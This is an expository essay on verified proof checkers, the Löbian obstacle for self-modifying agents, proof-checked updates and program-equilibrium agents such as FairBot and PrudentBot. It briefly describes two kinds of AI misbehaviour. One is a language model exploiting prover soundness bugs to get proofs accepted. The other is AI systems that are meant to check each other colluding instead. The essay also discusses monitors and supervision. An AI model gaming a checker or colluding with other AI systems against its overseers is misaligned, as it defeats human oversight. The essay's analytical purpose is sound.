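Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean have richer logics than HOL Light, and their checkers are harder to verify. The MetaCoq project has written a checker for Coq in Coq and proved it correct under certain assumptions. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) explains that the proof assumes that computations in Coq's logic terminate. It also takes as an axiom the guard checker, which decides which recursive definitions are allowed, and errors in guard checking have made Coq unsound in the past.

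Lean4Lean is Carneiro's checker for Lean 4, written in Lean. The program is complete and checked Mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original C++ kernel. The proof that the program is correct is much less advanced. Carneiro has proved basic facts about Lean's typing rules, but others remain conjectures, including that an expression has essentially only one type. His 2019 proof of this contained an error.

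The 2019 work also proved that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent, and the error doesn't affect this proof. The proof assumes ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. It doesn't directly cover Lean 4, which has new features.

The checker also can't be proved to always terminate, because Lean's rules allow computations that never end. Lean4Lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested recursive calls, which makes it incomplete but not unsound.

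### Small kernels and second opinions

Throughout Lean 3's history, nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel. The Lean 4 kernel added features, some for speed, and these introduced several soundness bugs. Carneiro considers three defences: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing helps least, because soundness bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of.

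A small kernel helps because people can read all of it, and an independent checker adds protection because two different programs are unlikely to contain the same error. HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle, a prover with a similar logic but a very different internal structure. Harrison relied on this to answer the worry that a bug in HOL Light might have produced the proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Lean4Lean gives less protection of this kind, since it follows the C++ kernel closely and reproduces most of the bugs and oddities that Carneiro found. But because the two are so similar, a proof about Lean4Lean would also be strong evidence about the C++ kernel.

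In the slides for his paper, Harrison judged that bugs in provers rarely lead to apparent proofs of real results, and that mistakes in specifications and models are more likely. Inconsistency of the logic is an even more remote concern. Even a contradiction in ZF wouldn't affect the heater, because 1,024 test cases confirm its one-pass invariant without set theory.

His point about prover bugs is weaker when a program writes the proofs. A person trying to prove a theorem will probably never stumble on a soundness bug, but a language model trained to get proofs accepted may find one and use it. Lean also lets code add theorems without sending them through the kernel. A separate tool, lean4checker, catches this by rechecking the finished files. Anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted source should run such a tool, preferably along with a checker written by someone else.

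### An agent that wants to replace itself

Engineers can decide to trust PA or ZF without a proof, but a program that acts only on proofs can't do that when it has to judge its own replacement. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats. They found that the most straightforward formalisation runs into what they named the Löbian obstacle.

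Suppose an agent runs the tank. It takes an action only if it has found a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. If it finds none, it switches the heater off for good. It could now install a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe:

1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
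2. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
3. So every action that the successor takes is safe.

T can prove line 1 from the text of the successor's program. Line 2 is □P → P, where P is "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, but the reason for building the successor was that it could find proofs the agent can't.

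By this argument, the agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself, so the problem isn't limited to a few updates that are safe but have no proof.

One workaround is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same statements about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses T₂. That successor can install one that uses T₁, which can install one that uses T₀, where the series ends. Each replacement also loses theorems, such as the consistency of T₁, which T₂ proves but T₁ doesn't.

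Starting with T₁₀₀ allows only 100 replacements. Starting with a system that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on also allows only finitely many, because its successor has to use some particular Tₙ, after which n replacements remain.

### Repairs and what they cost

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named the general problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. Trust in a more intelligent successor therefore has to rest on general reasons instead of a list of its actions.

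One repair from this line of research lets every generation use the same system. It adds to PA a number κ of unspecified size and a new axiom: if κ is positive and the system proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. Agents now look for proofs that an action keeps the tank safe for κ steps. An agent can approve its successor as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
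2. Otherwise, the agent proves directly that the tank is safe during the step in which it installs the successor.
3. The successor acts only on a proof that its action keeps the tank safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, the tank will be safe for at least κ − 1 steps.
4. Together that makes κ steps.

We can show by induction that the axiom is harmless. If κ is 0, the axiom imposes no condition. If everything the system proves is true when κ is n, then the axiom is true when κ is n + 1. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because the system can't prove that κ is positive. From outside the system, we can see that the argument works for every value of κ, so the tank is safe for any number of steps and therefore forever.

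The repair works for safety properties, but liveness properties are harder. Suppose an agent must ensure that a request for heat is eventually answered, and it may leave the request to its successor if it can prove that someone will answer it. If the agent fully trusted its successor's proofs, it could reason that the successor will either answer the request or have a proof that a later agent will, so it need not act now. Every generation could reason the same way, and the request would never be answered. This is the procrastination paradox. A deadline removes it, because the last agent before the deadline has nobody to leave the request to.

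The repair also doesn't let an agent approve a successor whose logic is stronger than its own. The agent still needs strict proofs about what its actions do, which for a physical plant means proofs about a model of the plant.

A second kind of repair replaces proofs with probabilities. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is an algorithm that gives every mathematical sentence a probability and keeps revising it. If we treat the probabilities as prices for bets, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the algorithm learns to trust its own later probabilities and to give a high probability to statements such as "PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than this", even for enormous lengths. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because a high probability is not a proof. But these results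 hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the algorithm is much too slow to use.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Reasoning with probabilities avoids the obstacle but gives up the certainty that made proofs attractive for safety.

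### Is safety under self-modification undecidable?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. The argument treats self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the text of any program x into the text of a new program Φ(x). It makes three assumptions:

- If two programs behave alike, their updates behave alike.
- A program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, and so does its update.
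- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status. Rice's theorem applies because whether an update changes that status depends only on how x behaves.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) is safe, even if we know that x is. The paper's own example refutes this. In that example, a program is "safe" if it returns a result on every input. Φ(x) keeps the result of x on input 0 but runs forever on every other input, so it is never safe. An algorithm that always prints "no" is therefore right for every x known to be safe. No algorithm can decide whether x itself is safe.

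For some update rules, no algorithm can decide in general whether an update is safe. Suppose the rule Φ replaces program x with a program Φ(x) that, on input y, runs machine number m for y steps, where m is the output of x on input 0. Φ(x) returns 0 if the machine hasn't halted by then, and otherwise runs forever. If x returns the same number m on every input, x is obviously safe. But Φ(x) is safe exactly when machine m never halts, which is undecidable in general. So whether anyone can predict the safety of an update depends on the update rule.

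Gumbau Mezquita also claims that persistent safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample is a heater controller that, with each update, waits one pass longer before it answers a request. Its behaviour changes every time, but the line of code that switches the heater off at 90 stays the same, so every version has the safety property. Gumbau Mezquita later concedes part of this, accepting that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes.

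Another of the paper's theorems concerns verifiers that evaluate a program only by its behaviour on finitely many inputs. For each such verifier, there is a series of programs that behave well on the inputs it tests and badly on others. This is a sound warning about testing. But Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any verifier that finishes must evaluate a program by a limited sample of its behaviour. A proof checker doesn't, since it checks a proof about the program's text, and such a proof can cover infinitely many runs.

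Young (2025) makes a milder claim in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, whose abstract lists as ongoing work a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Self-verification could still be practical, since verification tools regularly solve NP-complete problems about neural networks.

### Who supervises the supervisor

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no algorithm can do the job, having a second AI supervise the first leads to an endless regress. To judge everything that a general AI might do, the supervisor has to be at least as expressive, so it is also a general AI that modifies itself. It then needs its own supervisor, and the top supervisor is always unsupervised.

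The argument's weak point is its assumption that a supervisor has to match the system it supervises. A 400-line kernel can check proofs from a prover of any size, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A monitor that decides when a car must brake compares a distance with the result of a short formula, whatever kind of network drives the car. Neither the kernel nor the monitor needs to modify itself or predict what the system it supervises will do.

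The argument is stronger when nobody can specify what the supervisor should check, such as whether a long piece of advice is honest. A person or another AI then has to judge the advice, and either may be wrong. This difficulty comes from the missing specification rather than from undecidability.

### Updates that come with a proof

A system can keep changing safely if a small part of it stays fixed. Here `c` is the current controller, and anyone may submit an update `u` together with a text `p`, including `c` itself or a language model:

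```
repeat forever:
    run one pass of c
    if an update u has arrived with a text p:
        if p is a proof in T that u preserves the invariant: c := u
```

"Preserves the invariant" means that each pass of `u` keeps the invariant true when started from any state in which it holds, so the timing of the switch doesn't matter. If checking `p` takes a long time, the installer can spread the work over many passes while the old controller keeps running.

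Suppose that the first controller preserves the invariant and that whatever T proves about programs is true. Then every controller the installer accepts preserves the invariant, and by induction on the number of passes the invariant always holds. The argument assumes only once, from outside T, that T can be trusted, so the thousandth update needs no more trust than the first. This holds however clever the writer of an update is, provided that no update can change the installer.

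Gumbau Mezquita discusses such schemes as proof-carrying code. He objects that they make the system stop after each change and still give no general guarantee, because the checking step has none itself. But the system doesn't have to stop, since the old controller can keep running, and every approval is correct if the checker and T are sound. Nobody can guarantee that every safe update will come with a proof. If one doesn't, the tank keeps its old controller, at a loss of quality but not of safety.

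Löb's theorem applies again if an update may also replace the installer. To show that a new installer is safe, its author would have to prove in T that whatever T proves about later updates is true, which is line 2 of the earlier argument. The designers can avoid this by requiring a new version to contain the old installer word for word, which a simple text comparison can check. The system then needs human approval to adopt a stronger logic or correct an error in its checker. That restriction is reasonable for a heater or an aircraft, and most certification authorities would probably insist on it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could make these changes on its own.

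## Agents that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem prevents a program from approving a successor that trusts the same proofs, but it also makes two programs cooperate in a game where they can read each other's source code.

### A game between programs

Two people use the same computer, and each decides whether to open some private disk space to the other. Both are better off if both share than if neither does, but each does best by using the other's space and sharing nothing. Tennenholtz gives this example of the Prisoner's Dilemma in a paper on games between programs. With "cooperate" for sharing and "defect" for refusing, the payoffs might be:

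| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| A defects | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, neither can reward or punish the other later, so two players who each choose their best action both defect and get 0.

Cooperation benefits the players but may not benefit anyone else. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to model AI systems that are supposed to check each other but collude instead.

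Now suppose each person submits a program that receives the text of the other program and then cooperates or defects. A person who switches to a different program may thereby change what the opponent does. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person would gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. He proposed this program for both players, which later writers named CliqueBot:

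```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's text is the same as mine: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other text, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

The same method supports many outcomes besides full cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that any outcome the players can bring about, by fixed or random choices, occurs in some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they can secure on their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 0 by defecting. For example, A's program might always cooperate while B's cooperates with probability ¾, provided that the programs' texts match. A then gets 1.25 on average and B gets 2.25. A can't get a fairer deal by changing its program, because any change reduces A's payoff to 0.

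CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares texts. If one player adds a space or a comment, the two programs defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but the program would still defect against every opponent the programmer hadn't thought of.

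### An opponent that does the opposite

A better program would respond to what the opponent does, however its author wrote it. Ideally it would always halt, and it would cooperate with exactly those opponents that cooperate with it. No such program exists. Let `M` be any program that always halts, and build this opponent, which contains a copy of `M`:

```
Contrary(opponent):
    run M on the text of Contrary
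    if M cooperates: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

- If `M` cooperates with `Contrary`, then `Contrary` defects and `M` gets −1.
- If `M` defects against `Contrary`, then `Contrary` cooperates, so `M` has defected against a cooperator.

This is the argument that the halting problem is undecidable, with cooperating and defecting in place of halting and looping. It also shows that no program that always halts can predict every opponent correctly, because `M` could then copy the predicted action. Limiting the opponents to programs that always halt doesn't help, because `Contrary` always halts. But the argument requires an opponent that can run `M`. The programs in Tennenholtz's paper have no loops and can only compare texts, so nobody could write `Contrary` in that language.

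Undecidability can also affect the choice of a best reply. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* shows that in many repeated games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply.

### Whether reading source code is any use

Discussions of decision theory often assume that an agent with another agent's source code can find out how that agent decides. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* argues that, by Rice's theorem, no program can do this reliably for arbitrary source code. It also raises the question of whether this would prevent one agent from blackmailing another, since the blackmailer couldn't tell how its victim makes decisions.

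One reply points out that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about specific programs. Another mentions programming languages such as Coq, whose compilers accept only programs that are certain to halt. A third objects that the argument would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

The replies are correct, but they leave out the difficulty of verifying a program whose author may want it to be misleading. An engineer who wants to certify a controller can choose one that is easy to verify, but in this game the opponent's author chooses its source code.

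An agent can cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defect otherwise, so it doesn't have to judge every opponent. Such an agent contains a sound but incomplete verifier, like the one in the Linux kernel. Anyone who wants the agent to cooperate then has a reason to write a program that is easy to analyse. `Contrary` does badly because it is impossible to predict. An agent of this kind that always halts never finds a proof that `Contrary` cooperates, so it defects. `Contrary` then cooperates and gets −1, while the agent gets 3.

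### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study an agent of this kind called FairBot. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA):

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot": cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

No ordinary program can finish searching infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues therefore define FairBot by a statement of arithmetic, under which it cooperates if a proof exists and defects if none does. Arbital's *Modal combat* describes the same idea as giving each program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a search will end. A program that runs on a real computer needs a limit on the length of proofs, which the next section covers.

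When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. It isn't obvious what they will do. It seems that each would have to wait for the other, and both would search forever without finding a proof.

In fact they cooperate. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The two programs may have different texts. As before, □P means "P has a PA proof". PA proves each of these lines:

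1. □B → A, from the text of FairBot 1.
2. □A → B, from the text of FairBot 2.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. This meets each FairBot's condition, and both do cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof.

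The waiting argument fails because a proof about FairBot 2, unlike a simulation, does not have to follow FairBot 2's search to its end. Lines 1 and 2 state only what each program would do if a proof existed, which anyone can read from the programs' texts without running them. Löb's theorem then guarantees a finite proof of line 5. We can write out this proof by using "A and B" as the statement P in the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem. If both programs search through all texts in order of length, both eventually reach it.

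Löb's theorem was an obstacle for the agent trying to install a successor, because the agent needed □P → P for statements it couldn't already prove. Here PA can prove □P → P because the two programs respond to a proof of P by making P true. This doesn't require the general assumption that whatever PA proves is true.

The result depends on which proof the programs look for. A program could instead defect if PA proves that its opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise. Two such programs defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The same five lines show this if A and B now mean that the programs defect. Duclaux and colleagues confirm the result for a version with a limit on proof length, which they call CupodBot, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection".

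### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Suppose FairBot cooperates with some program X. Then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves only true statements about what programs do, X does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable and never gets −1.

This argument covers every possible opponent, including those whose behaviour no algorithm can predict. FairBot never mistakes a defector for a cooperator, though it may fail to recognise some cooperators. The argument assumes that whatever PA proves is true, which by Löb's theorem PA can't prove in general. The person who submits FairBot has to believe this assumption, but FairBot doesn't have to prove it.

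A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues. A player could get more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. The two versions can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything provable in some common system where the Löb argument works. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, so the two FairBots cooperate.

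The second of these FairBots can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. Assuming that PA is consistent, this opponent defects. But the FairBot's proof system has the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", from which it proves that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets −1. A common core of logic is enough for FairBots to cooperate with each other, but to be safe from exploitation, a FairBot needs a system that proves only true statements about programs.

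### PrudentBot and the stronger system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody. It gets 2 from that match, although it could get 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect. They argue that we shouldn't think of CooperateBot as a trusting person, because almost anything can play its part. For example, a cold virus plays it by not mutating into a form that would make its host much sicker, yet people don't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. If a player cares about the opponent's welfare, the payoffs should already reflect that, and the game may no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

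They therefore propose PrudentBot, which also tests how its opponent treats DefectBot, a program that always defects:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot": cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom when, for example, its opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can easily prove that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. So "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to "PA is consistent".

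By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has that consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would never find the second proof for FairBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would defect against a copy of itself for the same reason. Duclaux and colleagues explain that, in general, when an opponent defects because its proof search failed, the failure can't be proved in PA without the added assumption that PA is consistent.

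Using the stronger system for the second test doesn't make PrudentBot exploitable, because PrudentBot still cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The second test can only make it defect more often. Barasz and colleagues note that a system stronger than PA+1 would also work for the second test and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

### Who cooperates with whom

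These are the outcomes among the four programs. Each cell lists the row program's action, the column program's action, and the row program's payoff, in that order. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C: 2 | C, D: −1 | C, C: 2 | C, D: −1 |
| DefectBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 |
| FairBot | C, C: 2 | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
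| PrudentBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because PA+1 can't prove the false statement that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot because PA can't prove that DefectBot cooperates with them.

The match between PrudentBot and FairBot takes a little more work. Let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and B "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

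1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can check this proof, so PA proves that FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test.
2. Only the first test remains, so PA proves □B → A.
3. From FairBot's text, PA proves □A → B.
4. The Löb argument for two FairBots now applies unchanged, so both programs cooperate.

For PrudentBot against its own copy, we need PA+1 to prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. It does, because PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA doesn't prove that if it is consistent. The rest of the argument is the same.

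In every column of the table, PrudentBot gets at least as much as any other program. The forum post *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot against PrudentBot is also a strong Nash equilibrium. This means neither player can do better by being the only one to switch programs, and the two players can't both do better by switching together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two players who both defect would do better if they both cooperated.

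### Modal agents and how to compute their matches

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent decides by a formula about what PA can prove. The formula may mention how the opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but every such statement has to be inside a box. If X(Y) means "X cooperates with Y" and ⊥ stands for a contradiction, the two definitions are:

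- FairBot(X) is true exactly when □X(FairBot) is.
- PrudentBot(X) is true exactly when □X(PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)) both are.

The last box expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then that statement".

Each match between two modal agents gives a small set of equations, in which each action depends on whether PA can prove something about the other. Barasz and colleagues show that these equations always have exactly one solution, and that an algorithm can find it. They use the logic GL, which *A primer on provability logic* describes as propositional logic plus an operator read as "provable". Unlike arithmetic in general, GL is decidable. It can't express statements such as "for every number".

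One can compute a match by evaluating the formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □P counts as true if P was true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed statement is true there. Here are some results:

| Agent and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
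| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

In the first row, FairBot cooperates at each level because it cooperates at all lower levels. In the second, the formula reduces to □⊥, which is true only at level 0. In the third, it reduces to □□⊥, which is true only at levels 0 and 1.

A boxed statement can change only once, from true to false. A match involves finitely many boxed statements, so the actions eventually stop changing, and their final values are the agents' actual actions.

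This doesn't contradict the argument about `Contrary`, because a modal agent can't run its opponent. The closest it can come to `Contrary` is to cooperate exactly when PA proves that the opponent defects against it. Call this agent BoxedContrary. Against FairBot, the levels are:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | C | D | D |
| BoxedContrary | C | D | D | D |

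Both programs defect, so BoxedContrary fails to do the opposite of FairBot. FairBot defects because no proof exists that BoxedContrary cooperates. PA can't prove that a proof doesn't exist, so BoxedContrary never gets the proof it needs to cooperate.

Because a modal agent is restricted to boxed statements, it also can't respond to details of its opponent's text. If PA proves that two opponents act alike in every match, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot can treat such opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

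A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot has to check how its opponent acts towards a third agent, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent X considers only how its opponent acts towards X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too, so X can't distinguish the two and has to cooperate with both.

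Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checks its results. Duclaux and colleagues cite a 2026 library by A. M. Berns that also formalises modal agents in Lean.

### Why no agent is the best

PrudentBot does best in the table of four programs, but it doesn't do best against all other opponents. If any program may take part, someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except PrudentBot. Therefore, no program can do as well as possible against every opponent.

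Restricting the game to modal agents doesn't solve this. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example of a perverse opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 0 because it sensibly defects against DefectBot.

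An agent's weaknesses may also not show up against modal opponents. JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents, JustBot does what FairBot does, so none of them can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit it. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates, the program defects, and JustBot gets −1.

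Some opponents are willing to cooperate but are too complicated for a given agent to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues define a series of agents called WaitFairBot, numbered by K. Each cooperates only if a system stronger than PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and proving that WaitFairBot itself cooperates takes an even stronger system. The required systems get stronger as K grows. Barasz and colleagues state, with only a sketch of the proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. CooperateBot reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for every K, since any of these systems can prove that CooperateBot cooperates.

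Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough in practice, because one can expect to meet programs that ignore their opponents and programs that respond to them, but is unlikely to meet a TrollBot. They had no theorem to support this plausible guess about which opponents exist. They left open whether some weaker definition of "optimal" would be both achievable and useful. A later commenter on Arbital's page judged that the evidence points against any deeply useful definition. The commenter had moved on to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and regarded modal agents mainly as a way to illustrate a few basic ideas in decision theory.

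## Bounded proof search, misleading proofs and simulation

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It can't run on a real computer because its search for a proof may never end. A bounded version, FairBot(k), considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. It always halts because there are only finitely many texts of that length. But the argument that two FairBots cooperate used Löb's theorem, which guarantees a proof without limiting its length. If the shortest proof has more than k characters, two copies of FairBot(k) both defect.

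### Löb's theorem with a length limit

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016; journal version 2019) proves a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length. Let P(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit computable from k. Suppose f(k) grows fast enough and the proof system proves, for all k, "if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then P(k)". Then the system also proves P(k) for every k above some threshold.

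How fast it must grow depends on what it costs to write and check proofs. Critch assumes that:

- the system can write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does;
- it allows abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long expression only once;
- if a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists.

The limit f(k) must grow faster than E(c·log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, because checking a line of a proof mostly means comparing texts. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, as f(k) = k does.

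The proof follows the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem. Choose a second limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). Let ψ(k) be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then P(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Then the system can prove this fact in at most E(g(k)) characters.
2. Joining the two proofs gives a proof of P(k). If k is large, it has fewer than f(k) characters.
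3. By assumption, P(k) is then true.
4. Lines 1 to 3 establish ψ(k) for every large k. They make up one general proof, whose length N doesn't depend on k.
5. Applying the general proof to a particular k takes about 2N + log k characters, which is less than g(k) if k is large. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters.
6. P(k) follows from line 5 and ψ(k).

The proof stays short because only the number k itself gets longer. Even if k is 10¹⁰⁰, it has just 333 binary digits.

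For FairBot, let P(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot(k) finds one and cooperates, so P(k) is true. The theorem then applies with f(k) = k, so FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy for every large enough k. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether it would, and none of them got it right at first.

The two programs can differ in both their code and their limits. Critch's theorem covers any two agents that each cooperate whenever they can prove that the other does, if each agent's limit includes an allowance that grows with the length of its opponent's code. Such agents cooperate once both limits are large enough.

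Critch doesn't calculate how large that is. Duclaux and colleagues proved, for one specific version of PA, that E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. That is enough for the theorem, because k eventually exceeds (log k)¹⁶. If we ignore constants, this happens only when k reaches about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound, but these theorems don't show whether a limit of a million characters would be enough.

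The search is also slow, because trying all texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with their length. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order, so programs that try the right proof first would cooperate within a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run such a match. Duclaux and colleagues still consider the full search impractical, so they don't run the programs but prove what they would do.

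### Cooperating by default and defecting by default

Critch and colleagues call FairBot(k) DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". They compare it with CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. CupodBot cooperates even with DefectBot when the limit is 10 characters, because no proof is that short, but with a limit of a billion it finds the proof and defects.

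CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates. Yet if k is large, two copies of it defect against each other, just as they would without a limit on proof length. The derivation is the same as for FairBot(k), except that P(k) now means "CupodBot(k) defects against its copy". Critch and colleagues gave talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty and asked them what FairBot would do against its copy. About 95 percent expected the search to reach its limit without finding a proof and the program to defect.

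Critch and colleagues suggest that companies and other institutions should adopt a policy like FairBot's before they open their inner workings to each other. Otherwise, two institutions that cooperate only because they don't yet understand each other may both defect once they do. The theorems don't establish this, because they apply to agents that act on proofs.

The outcome when FairBot meets CupodBot was left open, with the conjecture that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Symmetry suggests a proof. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in one program's text gives the other's, so the two should act in opposite ways. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so only the conjectured outcome remains. This argument is incomplete because the exchange doesn't apply to the proof system itself, where a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the matching proof about defection.

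Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a symmetric proof system. It has a constant for each action, and its axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The conjecture is true in this system for every k. The argument doesn't apply to a system that codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1.

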